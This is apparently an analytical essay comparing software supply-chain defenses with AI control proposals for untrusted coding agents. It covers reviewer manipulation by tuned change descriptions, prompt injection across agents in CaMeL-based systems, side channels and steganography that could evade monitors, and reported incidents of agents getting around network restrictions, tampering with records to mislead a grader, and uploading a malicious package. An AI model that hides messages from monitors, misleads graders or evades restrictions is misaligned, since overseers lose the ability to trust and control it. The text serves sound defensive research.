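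In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. For most projects, then, a wrong or incomplete theorem statement is a more likely problem than a faulty kernel.

### How a description can sway a model reviewer

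Few bug fixes come with a formal specification, so teams often ask a second model to review the code. The untrusted agent writes the code, its comments and the description of the change, and the reviewer normally reads all three. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how models treat the findings of analysis tools, summarizes four experiments on whether the text accompanying the code affects the reviewer's verdict.

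Shahriar and colleagues added information such as an author's name or an earlier "safe" verdict to functions from a vulnerability dataset, and all eight models they tested were susceptible to it. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions for changes that contained 33 real vulnerabilities, then repeatedly revised the descriptions against working review systems. The systems eventually missed 32 of the 33. Thornton, by contrast, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

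Revising the description may explain the difference. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that crude reassurance can backfire by making a reviewer suspicious, so a fixed set of comments could easily have little effect while a carefully adjusted description has a large one. A test with 100 samples could also miss a modest effect. The 32 of 33 is the more relevant figure for a public project where a stranger can try repeatedly, or for an agent that learns from each rejection. It isn't a normal miss rate, since most changes don't come with a description tuned against the reviewer. Attackers in FAR.AI's judging experiment also found text that won undeserved approval.

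In the fourth experiment, ALIBI, hiding comments that the reviewer couldn't verify worked better than telling the reviewer to distrust them. This suggests that a team can have the model review the code alone first and record its verdict. A second pass can then compare the code with the description, since a reviewer needs to know what a change is for to judge whether it achieves that purpose. The description shouldn't be able to cancel an objection from the first pass.

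### A thousand changes and two reviewers

Even a fairly accurate reviewer has trouble when harmful changes are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

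The review flags about 58 changes, and only one in seven of them is harmful. Among the changes that pass, roughly one in 470 is harmful, compared with one in 100 before the review, but two harmful changes still reach the users.

Shahriar and colleagues concluded that the added information mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, not how well it told good code from bad. In the example, a reassuring description might lower the detection rate from 80 to 60 percent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 2 percent. The reviewer would then miss four harmful changes instead of two and raise about 20 false alarms instead of 50. A team that measured only false alarms would think the reviewer had improved.

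Suppose the team adds a second reviewer with the same error rates and stops any change that either one flags. Let m be the probability that one reviewer misses a harmful change, here 0.2, and let ρ be the correlation between the two reviewers' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The probability that both miss it is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

| Correlation between errors | Harmful changes both miss | False alarms |
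|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 on average | about 97 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 on average | about 73 |
| 1 | 2 | about 50 |

If the errors are independent, the second reviewer removes four fifths of the remaining harm but nearly doubles the false alarms. If both reviewers always make the same errors, the second one changes nothing. Two runs of the same model probably fall somewhere in between.

Errors can be correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common, because some changes are harder to judge than others. Suppose five of the ten harmful changes are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while the other five are subtle and each reviewer catches 60 percent. Each reviewer catches 80 percent overall, but two reviewers who work separately will both miss 0.8 changes on average, twice as many as the simple calculation gives. That number rises further if an attacker prepares only subtle changes.

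A reviewer that is a copy of the model it checks can catch many problems but still miss some. In Houlamy and colleagues' conversions, one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 converted each task and another reviewed the result. The reviewer asked for corrections on 173 of the 180 tasks and found security problems in 67, but it approved two faulty conversions, one of which revealed the expected answer in a comment. The attacking model, also Claude Opus 5.5, later exploited both. Copies of the same model can therefore make less correlated errors if they have different tasks. A team could have one model read a change for flaws and another try to make the changed program misbehave, instead of asking both for a general opinion.

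### What to ask of a person

Human reviewers also make errors and share blind spots, so the same arithmetic applies to them. In the example, a maintainer who investigates the flagged changes finds nothing wrong with six out of seven, and may start to dismiss flags without looking. Odersky and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems that keep asking users to approve risky actions.

A team can measure its reviewers by occasionally adding a known flaw to the review queue, such as an old bug it has already fixed, and counting how many people notice. It should run these trials in a copy of the project that can't feed into a release. Giving half of the trial changes a confident description and the other half none would show how much the description affects the verdict. Twenty such changes give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be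 from about 60 to 90 percent.

A person's time is better spent on decisions that no program can make. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful reader would have caught both faulty conversions, and recommend that a person review each conversion unless someone has run an attack campaign like theirs. In Lean, a mathematician can usually judge a short theorem statement but can't read millions of lines of proof. For the login fix in report 412, programs can confirm that the patch changes only one file, passes the old tests and contains no hidden characters. The maintainer can then concentrate on whether addresses from the office network should skip the login check.

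## Software supply-chain isolation compared with AI control proposals

After a maintainer accepts the login fix, a build machine still has to turn the source code into a program, and a registry has to deliver it. Anyone who interferes along the way can give users a program that no maintainer approved. Developers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with human attackers in mind. AI control proposals address a related problem, in which the model writing the code may work against the people using it.

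### From source code to a verified release

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting the path from source code to finished package. It relies on provenance, which SLSA's *Tracks* describes as a record of who built an artifact, by what process and from what inputs. *Tracks* lists 1.2 as the current version.

The process also uses hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. A release of the login fix could go like this:

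1. The maintainers merge the fix. Git identifies the resulting version of the project by a commit hash.
2. A hosted build service starts a fresh environment, fetches that commit and builds the package.
3. The service records the repository, the commit, the build process and the package's hash. It signs the record with a key that the project's own build scripts can't reach.
4. The registry distributes the package with the signed record.
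5. The user's installer checks the signature and compares the package's hash with the recorded one. It also checks that the repository and build service are the ones it expects.

Someone who steals an upload token, as in the Cline case, can upload a package but can't get the build service to sign a matching record for it. This protects only users whose installers check for that record.

SLSA's *Build* defines three levels of protection above zero, which has no requirements.

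| Build level | What it requires | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Forging the record, which is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build | An attack on the build, which may be easy |
| 3 | The service keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build, including by insiders | Exploiting a flaw in the service, which is beyond most attackers |

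A shared cache can break the isolation that level 3 requires. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes how attackers poisoned the build cache of Ultralytics, a computer-vision project, in December 2024 and got malicious releases onto PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The first malicious releases came from the project's real build workflow, so they had genuine provenance records. These records correctly named the repository and the workflow but didn't show that another run had tampered with the cache. They did help investigators work out that the malicious code had entered during the build.

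SLSA's build levels don't cover how the source code was written. The final version of SLSA 1.2 has a separate source track for that. Level 2 of this track covers a project's history and provenance, level 3 covers continuous enforcement of technical controls, and level 4 requires two-party review of changes.

### Builds without a network and builds that others can repeat

Build scripts often download packages as they run, so the same commit can produce a different program tomorrow. To avoid this, a build system can download everything on a list, check each item against a recorded hash, and cut off network access before the build starts. The package manager Nix works roughly this way and allows a download during a build only if someone has declared the result's hash in advance. SLSA's current build levels don't require builds to run offline, although an early version did at its highest level.

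An offline build includes only the packages on its list, but some of those may be unsafe. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports researchers' finding that coding agents had installed unknown packages on companies' machines. One of the researchers said that both the agents and the people supervising them accept vendors' documentation as true. If an agent adds such a package to the list, the offline build will include it.

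A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. For two builders and source code S,

hash(build₁(S)) = hash(build₂(S)).

If two organizations publish the same hash, an attacker who wants to alter the program has to compromise both in the same way. Producing matching hashes takes work because programs often store the build time, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed the files. Debian, a Linux distribution, has been removing such differences from its packages since 2013. SLSA mentions reproducible builds only as one way to produce trustworthy provenance.

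### Building code from strangers

A project that tests outside contributions has to run strangers' code before accepting it. On GitHub, a contributor usually works in a fork and opens a pull request. The ordinary trigger for testing it, `pull_request`, runs the job with a read-only token and without the project's secrets.

Another trigger, pull_request_target, gives the workflow access to secrets and can give it write access. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe by default because the workflow and the code both come from the project's main branch. It becomes dangerous when the workflow fetches and runs the stranger's version, often to test it with a private package registry. Even installing the project's packages can run the stranger's code.

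GitHub Security Lab recommends splitting the work between two jobs. An unprivileged job builds and tests the contribution, saves its results as artifacts and exits. A privileged job then starts in a separate environment, reads the artifacts and posts a comment. The privileged job may read a test result or a number, but it must not run a program that the first job built.

In GitHub Security Lab's sample, the first job saves the pull request's number, and the second, privileged job posts the comment "Everything is OK" on the pull request with that number. Because the first job runs untrusted code from the pull request, that code could save a different number and make the comment appear on someone else's pull request. The privileged job should therefore check the number against GitHub's own record of the change that started the run.

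Some projects instead let a maintainer approve a contribution for testing by adding a label. The contributor may push new code after the maintainer adds the label but before the job starts, so the job may test code nobody has reviewed. GitHub Security Lab recommends labels only as a temporary measure.

GitHub began enforcing part of this advice in 2026. Almost every workflow uses a component called checkout to copy code onto the build machine. On June 18, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of checkout, which by default blocks fetching a fork's pull request in a privileged workflow. Maintainers can turn this protection off with a setting that has "unsafe" in its name. GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for July 16, but projects that had pinned checkout to an exact version, normally a sensible precaution, had to upgrade it themselves. The new default also doesn't cover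 code that a workflow fetches with other commands, or workflows that start when somebody comments on an issue.

GitHub then decided to block pull_request_target itself in public repositories unless a project explicitly allows it. It later postponed enforcement by a month and left out private repositories (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Fiedler and Larson connect the trigger to malicious releases of two more Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, in March 2026. An attack on a workflow of the security scanner Trivy led to a compromised Trivy release three weeks later, which exposed a publishing token.

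### The xz release

The chain from source to release can also fail when a maintainer is the attacker. xz is a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 published two versions with a back door. On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's library, so anyone with a certain secret key could have run commands on those machines.

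Most of the xz back door was in the public repository, inside binary files that looked like test data. The script that built it into the library was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that distributions download. Such archives normally contain generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so this difference didn't stand out. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. The compromised versions had mainly reached distributions' test editions. Distributions returned to older versions, and xz's original maintainer later published a clean release.

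Reproducible builds from the archive would not have helped, because everyone would have built the same compromised library. Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the script. Having a hosted service generate the archive from the repository could also have exposed it, as long as users insisted on the archive's provenance.

But Jia Tan could also have put the script in the repository. More people could have seen it there, though the binary files had been in the repository for about a month without anyone raising an alarm. A rule requiring two people to approve each change would have depended on the other maintainer, a volunteer with little time for the project.

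### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's second compiler

Even when a release archive exactly matches its source code, the compiler, which translates that code into a program a computer can run, could add malicious code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use each version to build the next. Thompson described a compiler that added a back door whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it inserted the code that did both of these things. Its author could then delete that code from the compiler's source, and each new version would still have the hidden behavior.

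Someone who read the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong. Two independent builders would also get identical programs if both used the compromised compiler.

David A. Wheeler's reply, which he presented in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its source code, and T a compiler from a different origin. Write T(S) for the program that T produces from S. The tester computes

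B = T(S), then D = B(S),

and checks whether D = A.

B and A contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful to S, they behave the same way, so they produce the same output when they compile S. If the developers originally built A by having it compile its own source, D should match A bit for bit. A mismatch may mean A contains something its source doesn't, but it could also have a harmless cause, such as a stored date. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including a Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately compromised.

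T can contain back doors as long as none of them affects this particular compilation, so an attacker would have to compromise T in a matching way. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows that A corresponds to S, but somebody still has to read S.

### A pinned version that nobody compared

Pinning is a simpler way to tie a program to code that somebody has reviewed. The reviewer approves one commit, and the installer uses that commit's hash to request exactly that version. Plugin marketplaces for coding agents adopted pinning because attackers had taken over the repositories behind plugins already in use. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* counts 925 hijacked skills, a type of agent add-on, affecting 134,000 agents.

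In September 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git can interpret one name in more than one way, so the plugin's owner could substitute different code when an agent requested the reviewed commit. The agent would then report that it had successfully installed the reviewed version.

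According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix takes one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit is on disk and stops if it isn't the pinned one. By September 21, Anthropic had fixed Claude Code and OpenAI had fixed Codex. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, says marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs inside the agent. That seems right, since only the agent can examine what it is about to run. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with the Cline compromise seven months earlier.

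### A faithful build of a bad change

Suppose all these measures work. The login fix is supposed to skip the check for the office network, 10.20.0.0/16, but the agent writes 10.0.0.0/8, which covers 256 times as many addresses. The maintainer overlooks the difference and merges the change.

A login program that trusts the wrong addresses can reach the user even when all of the following checks work correctly. The build service fetches the right commit and builds it offline from the listed packages. A second organization repeats the build and gets an identical file. The compiler has passed Wheeler's test, the signature is valid, and the user's installer confirms that the package matches its provenance.

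The checks establish that the user's program is exactly what compiling the maintainers' merged source code produces. If that source code contains the wrong range, so does the program, regardless of why the agent wrote it. Provenance becomes useful again once somebody notices the flaw, because it shows which releases contain the bad commit.

### The premise of AI control

AI control proposals call for safeguards that hold even if the untrusted model itself is hostile and works against them. This assumes only that developers can't rule out a hostile model, not that today's models are plotting anything.

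The first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and the UK government published in January 2025, described scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and found that experts disagreed widely about how likely these scenarios were. Laboratories have since reported less extreme behavior from their own models. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, for example, agents repeatedly got around network restrictions, and some tampered with their records to mislead a grader.

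*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the model discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

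Signed provenance would not have made that package safe, because it can accurately record how a malicious author built a malicious package. A working network restriction would have prevented the upload. Both incidents suggest that a safeguard shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation, though neither shows a model with a long-term plan against its developer.

### An insider who can't be fired

| | Supply-chain practice | AI control proposals |
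|---|---|---|
| Suspected party | Mainly outsiders, people with stolen credentials, and insiders who tamper with a build | The model that wrote the code |
| What provenance can prove | Which source and process produced a package | Which model and inputs produced a change, if the operators record them |
| Volume of output | What people have time to write | What the operators can pay for |
| Repeated attempts | Getting caught can cost someone a job or an account | The same model may return in the next run |
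| Shared flaws | Reviewers have some blind spots in common with authors | The reviewer may be a copy of the author |

SLSA's threat model includes insiders, but its build track protects the build from them and doesn't assess whether the code they submit is safe. GitHub's rules for forks are closer to AI control because they treat the contributor as potentially malicious. However, that protection depends on where the code comes from. GitHub Security Lab explains that a pull request from a branch in the project's own repository can run with secrets because its author already has write access. If a coding agent pushes its work to such a branch, GitHub may give its code the same access as a trusted colleague's. The new checkout default doesn't prevent this because it affects only forks.

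Provenance records could include the model's version, its instructions and everything it read. They would help a team find every change made by a faulty model, or every run in which the model read a hostile bug report. They wouldn't reveal the model's aims, just as the XZ Utils commit history didn't reveal Jia Tan's.

Requiring two people to review every change can become impractical when an agent submits many changes. If each reviewer spends 20 minutes per change, a contributor who submits five changes a week creates 3 hours and 20 minutes of review work. An agent that submits 1,000 a week creates about 667 hours, enough to occupy 17 people full time. The team then has to accept fewer changes, review some less carefully, or hand part of the review to another model.

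The risk from repeated attempts depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose reviewers miss a planted flaw 20 percent of the time. If a person who gets caught loses access for good, their chance of ever succeeding is 20 percent. If they can keep trying, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 99 percent. As with repeated prompt injections, the true figure would probably be lower, but the difference remains large. SLSA says its second build level deters people such as employees who could be fired. A model has no job to lose, and a team that rejects its flawed change usually assumes it was a mistake and runs the same model again.

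Wheeler's method suggests that a copy of the agent is a weak reviewer of the agent's work, much as compiling S twice with the same compromised compiler proves nothing. But code review lacks an exact comparison like Wheeler's. Two faithful compilers can produce identical files, so any difference is visible, while two good reviewers may disagree about the same change.

Using people doesn't guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than independent errors would explain.

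### Whether AI needs its own approach

One reason to think insider-threat practice is enough is that the proposed safeguards are familiar. Banks and software companies already limit each employee's access, require two people for dangerous actions and keep logs that the employee can't edit. The failures at OpenAI were also familiar, and included a shared credential, a vulnerable proxy and an alert that didn't stop the run. Pillar's sandbox findings likewise involved ordinary programs that trusted files they shouldn't have. GitHub (2026) now offers rules that separate the right to contribute code from the right to start workflows and that list Copilot as an actor alongside human users.

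A separate set of AI safeguards could also distract teams from these basics. If a team's agent can read the publishing token, the team has little reason to study exotic threats before removing the token.

The case for a separate approach is that insider programs depend on facts about people. Employers check references, most employees are honest, and conspiracies are hard to organize because any member may report the others. If a company uses one model to write, test and review code, any aim the model has is present in all three roles. The copies may not need to communicate, since they can reach the same conclusion from the same information. Few companies would let one employee fill all three roles, but they can easily let one model do so because each copy looks like a separate worker.

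Operators can also check models in ways that would be impossible or unacceptable with employees. They can run the same model on the same task a hundred times, record everything it does, and plant tests without asking its consent. If one copy is proven to have committed sabotage, that is evidence about every copy, so operators can withdraw all of them at once. These checks are less useful if the model can recognize a test.

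Insider practice therefore covers most of what a team should do to its machines and credentials, but it falls short mainly in code review. The team can have the bug-fixing agent submit changes from a fork with no secrets, as a stranger would, and cap the number of open changes at what the maintainers can read. When a reviewer finds a flaw that looks deliberate, the team should stop the agent and examine its earlier changes before letting it try again.

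## How permitted outputs can still carry hidden influence

Even when an agent submits its work as a stranger would, it chooses among the outputs that the receiving side permits. If the agent has read private data, its choice can reveal some of that data. The choice can also steer the person or program that acts on the output, even if the agent has read nothing private.

### Lampson's confinement problem

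The problem is older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The computer can stop the program from opening the customer's other files, but the program might still pass the data it works on to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem, and he sorted the escape routes into three kinds:

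- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels** carry information that the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill for using the program.
- **Covert channels** aren't meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can slow the whole computer down, and another program can measure the delay.

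An agent's permitted output is most like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. The service's owner has to receive the bill, so the computer can't block it. Lampson estimated that a restricted format would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak, the customer would have to calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner could only accept or refuse the job. Lampson called this masking, meaning that the party a leak would harm determines everything that enters the channel.

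Masking a covert channel hurts performance more, because the operating system may have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity. Lampson's less wasteful alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. Steven Lipner reached a similar conclusion in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow systems unreasonably.

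Lampson also considered programs that do their job badly. He knew of no general technical remedy except certifying the program, but he noted that wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence, which a leak usually does not.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it would mean for a system to have no such routes. Group A does not interfere with group B if nothing A's members do changes what B's members see. To test this, take any sequence of commands w, delete every command that came from group A, and compare what a member b of group B sees in the two cases:

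output(w, b) = output(w without A's commands, b).

The equation has to hold for every sequence and every member of B. Garby and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in the theorem they proved for their agent language.

Noninterference between a coding agent and a maintainer would require the maintainer's screen to look the same whether or not the agent did any work. A useful agent can't satisfy that, because the maintainer is supposed to see its fix. The team can still require noninterference between parts of the system that have no reason to communicate, such as two runs that handle different customers' reports.

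The definition covers only the outputs included in the designer's model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer did not try to describe information that users get outside the system or infer from facts they are allowed to see. If the model leaves out timing, a system can satisfy the definition and still reveal a secret through its delays.

Microsoft's FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference, which stops secret data from flowing directly into a public place. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* explains that full noninterference would practically forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Under explicit secrecy, an observer may still infer something from the order of the agent's tool calls, and the guarantee doesn't cover timing or the length of network packets.

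### Counting the possible messages

Since a useful agent has to have some influence, it helps to know how much its output can carry. If a permitted output is one of N possible messages, its capacity in bits is

C = log₂ N.

One bit distinguishes two messages, and every further bit doubles the number.

Suppose the agent labels a bug report with one of 4 severities, one of 32 components, and either the number of one of 10,000 earlier issues or "none". The number of possible labels is

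4 × 32 × 10,001 = 1,280,128,

so a label carries at most about 20.3 bits. Now suppose the agent may write a note of 260 tokens instead, using a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The capacity becomes

260 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 4,300 bits,

which is more than 200 times as much. These are upper limits. Most sequences of 260 tokens are gibberish, so a note that has to look normal carries much less. If eight next tokens were equally plausible at each step, the note could carry 3 bits per token, or 780 bits.

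Small messages add up, because k messages can carry up to k × C bits. The table shows how many outputs it would take to convey a 256-bit encryption key.

| Output | Capacity | Outputs needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 256 |
| One of five categories | 2.3 bits | 111 |
| The bug label | 20.3 bits | 13 |
| A normal-looking note | 780 bits | 1 |

An agent that labels 1,000 reports can convey about 20,300 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. Lampson pointed out that even a very noisy channel can work reliably, though perhaps slowly, as long as the program has some effect on what the other side observes. The total amount conveyed also matters if a developer later trains another model on the agent's collected notes, since those notes can pass on traits as well as facts.

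Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. Destroying the agent's machine after every run only partly meets this requirement, because the agent can still read labels from earlier runs in the bug tracker.

The count must also include everything else the recipient can observe. If the agent submits ten labels in an order of its choice, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. The choice of order adds about 21.8 bits, slightly more than an eleventh label would.

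### Why one bit can be too much

Capacity in bits is a good measure of leaks, because a secret has a definite size, but a poor measure of the harm a decision can do. If a release goes out whenever the agent answers "yes" when asked whether a fix is ready, that one bit can determine whether every user gets a flawed login program. A 4,300-bit note may do no harm if nobody acts on it.

FIDES ranks output types by capacity, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom and free text at the top. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer trigger an important action because untrusted data contributed only one bit. That is reasonable if the team could tolerate either answer, as it could any of the five email categories, but the bit count doesn't establish this. Garby and colleagues object that on a given run nobody can tell whether an accepted value is the harmless answer the designer had in mind or a real leak.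 They also note that this exception was switched off in FIDES's own evaluation.

A short reference can bring in far more information than it contains. The issue number in the bug label carries at most 13.3 bits, but if another agent opens that issue, those bits select a whole page of text that a stranger may have written. The receiving side should treat the linked page as part of the message.

### Nine channels and what narrows them

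| Channel | What narrows it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Fixed fields, or passing the text along as data that no planning model reads | Whatever the final reader takes from it |
| Choice among equally valid answers | One standard answer, or a random pick by the receiving side | Choices that nobody recognized as equivalent |
| Order and length | Sorting lists and fixing lengths | Which items are on the list |
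| Numerical detail | Rounding, or recomputing the number | The rounded value |
| Names and metadata | Names, dates and identifiers that the receiving side generates | Names that need a meaning, such as those of functions |
| Timing | Release at fixed times | Whether the result was ready in time |
| Errors and retries | One uniform failure result and a limit on attempts | Whether the run succeeded |
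| Subtle flaws in code | Tests, proofs, review and gradual release | Flaws that every check misses |
| Persuasion of a reader | Checking the evidence before reading the agent's explanation | Misleading claims that look plausible and are hard to check |

Free text is especially risky when one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before any component reads untrusted data. A user asked the system to post a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the details to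 an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own plan.

On a multi-agent benchmark, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent had its own copy of it. No attack succeeded once the coordinating agent kept its instructions free of untrusted text and passed that text separately as data. Even then, untrusted data can influence which of the plan's permitted branches an agent takes.

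Error messages can reveal information that the rest of the design hides. Jiang and colleagues' memory system, PerMIT, keeps untrusted entries away from the privileged model. If the privileged model saw an error when the untrusted store filled up, the error would reveal how much data an attacker had put there. Jiang and colleagues therefore require the store to discard entries silently.

Limiting how much information an output can carry does little to prevent flaws in code. The faulty login fix used the address range 10.0.0.0/8 instead of 10.20.0.0/16. The essential mistake was in the number after the slash, which has 33 possible values, or about 5 bits. Any format that can hold the right value can also hold the wrong one, so the team has to rely on checks that examine what the code does.

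Persuasion can also work entirely through content that the rules permit. The only two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment as a text file instructed. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Removing the agent's ability to endorse untrusted data blocks this attack, but also blocks honest requests of the same kind. When Garby and colleagues did this with two models, the share of completed tasks fell from 75 to 62.5 percent for one and from about 65 to 54 percent for the other, with wide margins of error.

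A person can be misled in the same way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a summary that repeats a document's planted instruction to forward a file. An employee who reads the summary might then forward the file. Experienced people can be fooled too. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

### Side channels in CaMeL

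CaMeL controls which data may reach which tool, but an observer can also learn something from how a plan runs. The summary in Aktagon's *CaMeL* lists two such side channels among the known limitations.

The number of requests a plan makes can reveal private information even if the requests contain none. Suppose a plan requests a public web page once for every unpaid invoice. The site's owner can count the requests to learn the number of invoices. CaMeL has a strict mode for such cases. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, recommend turning it on automatically for any loop whose length depends on a secret. They also suggest capping the number of repetitions or combining the requests into one. A cap of ten still allows eleven different counts, from zero to ten, so up to about 3.5 bits can leak. A single combined request reveals nothing through the count, as long as the plan sends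 it even when there are no invoices.

The other leak comes from errors. If a plan stops only when an account balance is below a certain amount, anyone who notices that it stopped learns one bit about the balance. Aktagon describes this leak as reduced but not eliminated. Tallam and Miller propose returning success and failure in the same format and with the same timing, but report no tests of these remedies.

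Leaking a single bit per run might be tolerable, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop outside the part that tracks data, so repeated failures can reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's developers also acknowledge this problem. CaMeL censors what it passes back from a failed attempt, but without a formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues also found a leak in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a plan changes it because of secret data. If the secret data causes the plan to skip the change, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about that data. Their own language stops a run if the program tries to update a public conversation as a result of secret data.

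Whether a program finishes can reveal information about hidden data, and their theorem bounds this leak. For two inputs that differ only in data the observer is not allowed to see, the statistical distance between the observable results is at most the average of the program's probabilities of failing to finish on each input. If those probabilities are 2 and 4 percent, the distance is at most 3 percent.

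Their agent also avoids the retry leak by testing its plan on made-up data. It repairs the plan until it works, then runs it on the real account. This is a good solution where realistic test data is available. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL doesn't retry failed plans.

### Why nobody can guarantee detection

If a team leaves these channels open, a monitor will have difficulty detecting hidden messages. Simmons illustrated this problem in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. As Hopper, Langford and von Ahn retell it in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden detects a code, both go into solitary confinement. They therefore need messages that look completely ordinary. Hiding a message's existence in this way is called steganography, whereas encryption hides only its contents.

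Hopper and colleagues measure the warden's success by comparing two probabilities. For any test the warden could run in a realistic amount of time, the advantage is

|P(alarm, given a hidden message) − P(alarm, given an ordinary message)|.

A hiding method is secure if the advantage is negligible for every such test. A test that caught 90 percent of the hidden messages would then also flag about 90 percent of the ordinary ones. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods exist even if the warden knows the method and can study as many ordinary messages as it likes. The proof relies on four assumptions:

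- Alice and Bob share a secret key that the warden doesn't have.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.
- Alice can draw sample messages from exactly the same distribution as her ordinary ones.
- Her ordinary messages vary enough that she has probable alternatives to choose from.

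Later work showed that some of these assumptions can be weaker. *Public Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) gives methods for parties who have never shared a secret, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Randomness Efficient Steganography* (2009) gives a method that assumes nothing about the warden's computing power, provided the message is short enough for the shared key. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) shows that secure hiding does not necessarily require one-way functions, contrary to what Hopper, von Ahn and Langford argued in a 2009 journal version of the original paper.

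The sampling assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person may be unable to produce independent samples of their own writing, and that a real warden would take advantage of this. A language model comes closer to meeting the assumption, since it computes a probability for every next token. But software outside the model normally picks each token at random according to those probabilities, so the model would have to hide its message by shifting them.

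Two copies of one model also lack an obvious secret key, because the operators have the same parameters. However, nobody can read most of what those parameters encode, so some of it might serve as a key in practice. The warden in the theory also has access to messages that are certainly ordinary, whereas a real team that distrusts its agent has no honest copy to compare it with.

Current models' measured ability to hide messages varies with the model and the task, and these measurements can't establish what a later model will be able to do. Monitoring can still be useful, because a careless sender may well get caught. But the theory means that a team can't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a channel is free of hidden messages.

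Altering the messages isn't guaranteed to remove hidden content either. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences to disrupt hidden messages. Hopper and colleagues proved that a hidden message can survive when the censor can make only limited changes to the text. A second model that paraphrases the agent's note may destroy some hidden content, but the team can't assume that it destroys all of it.

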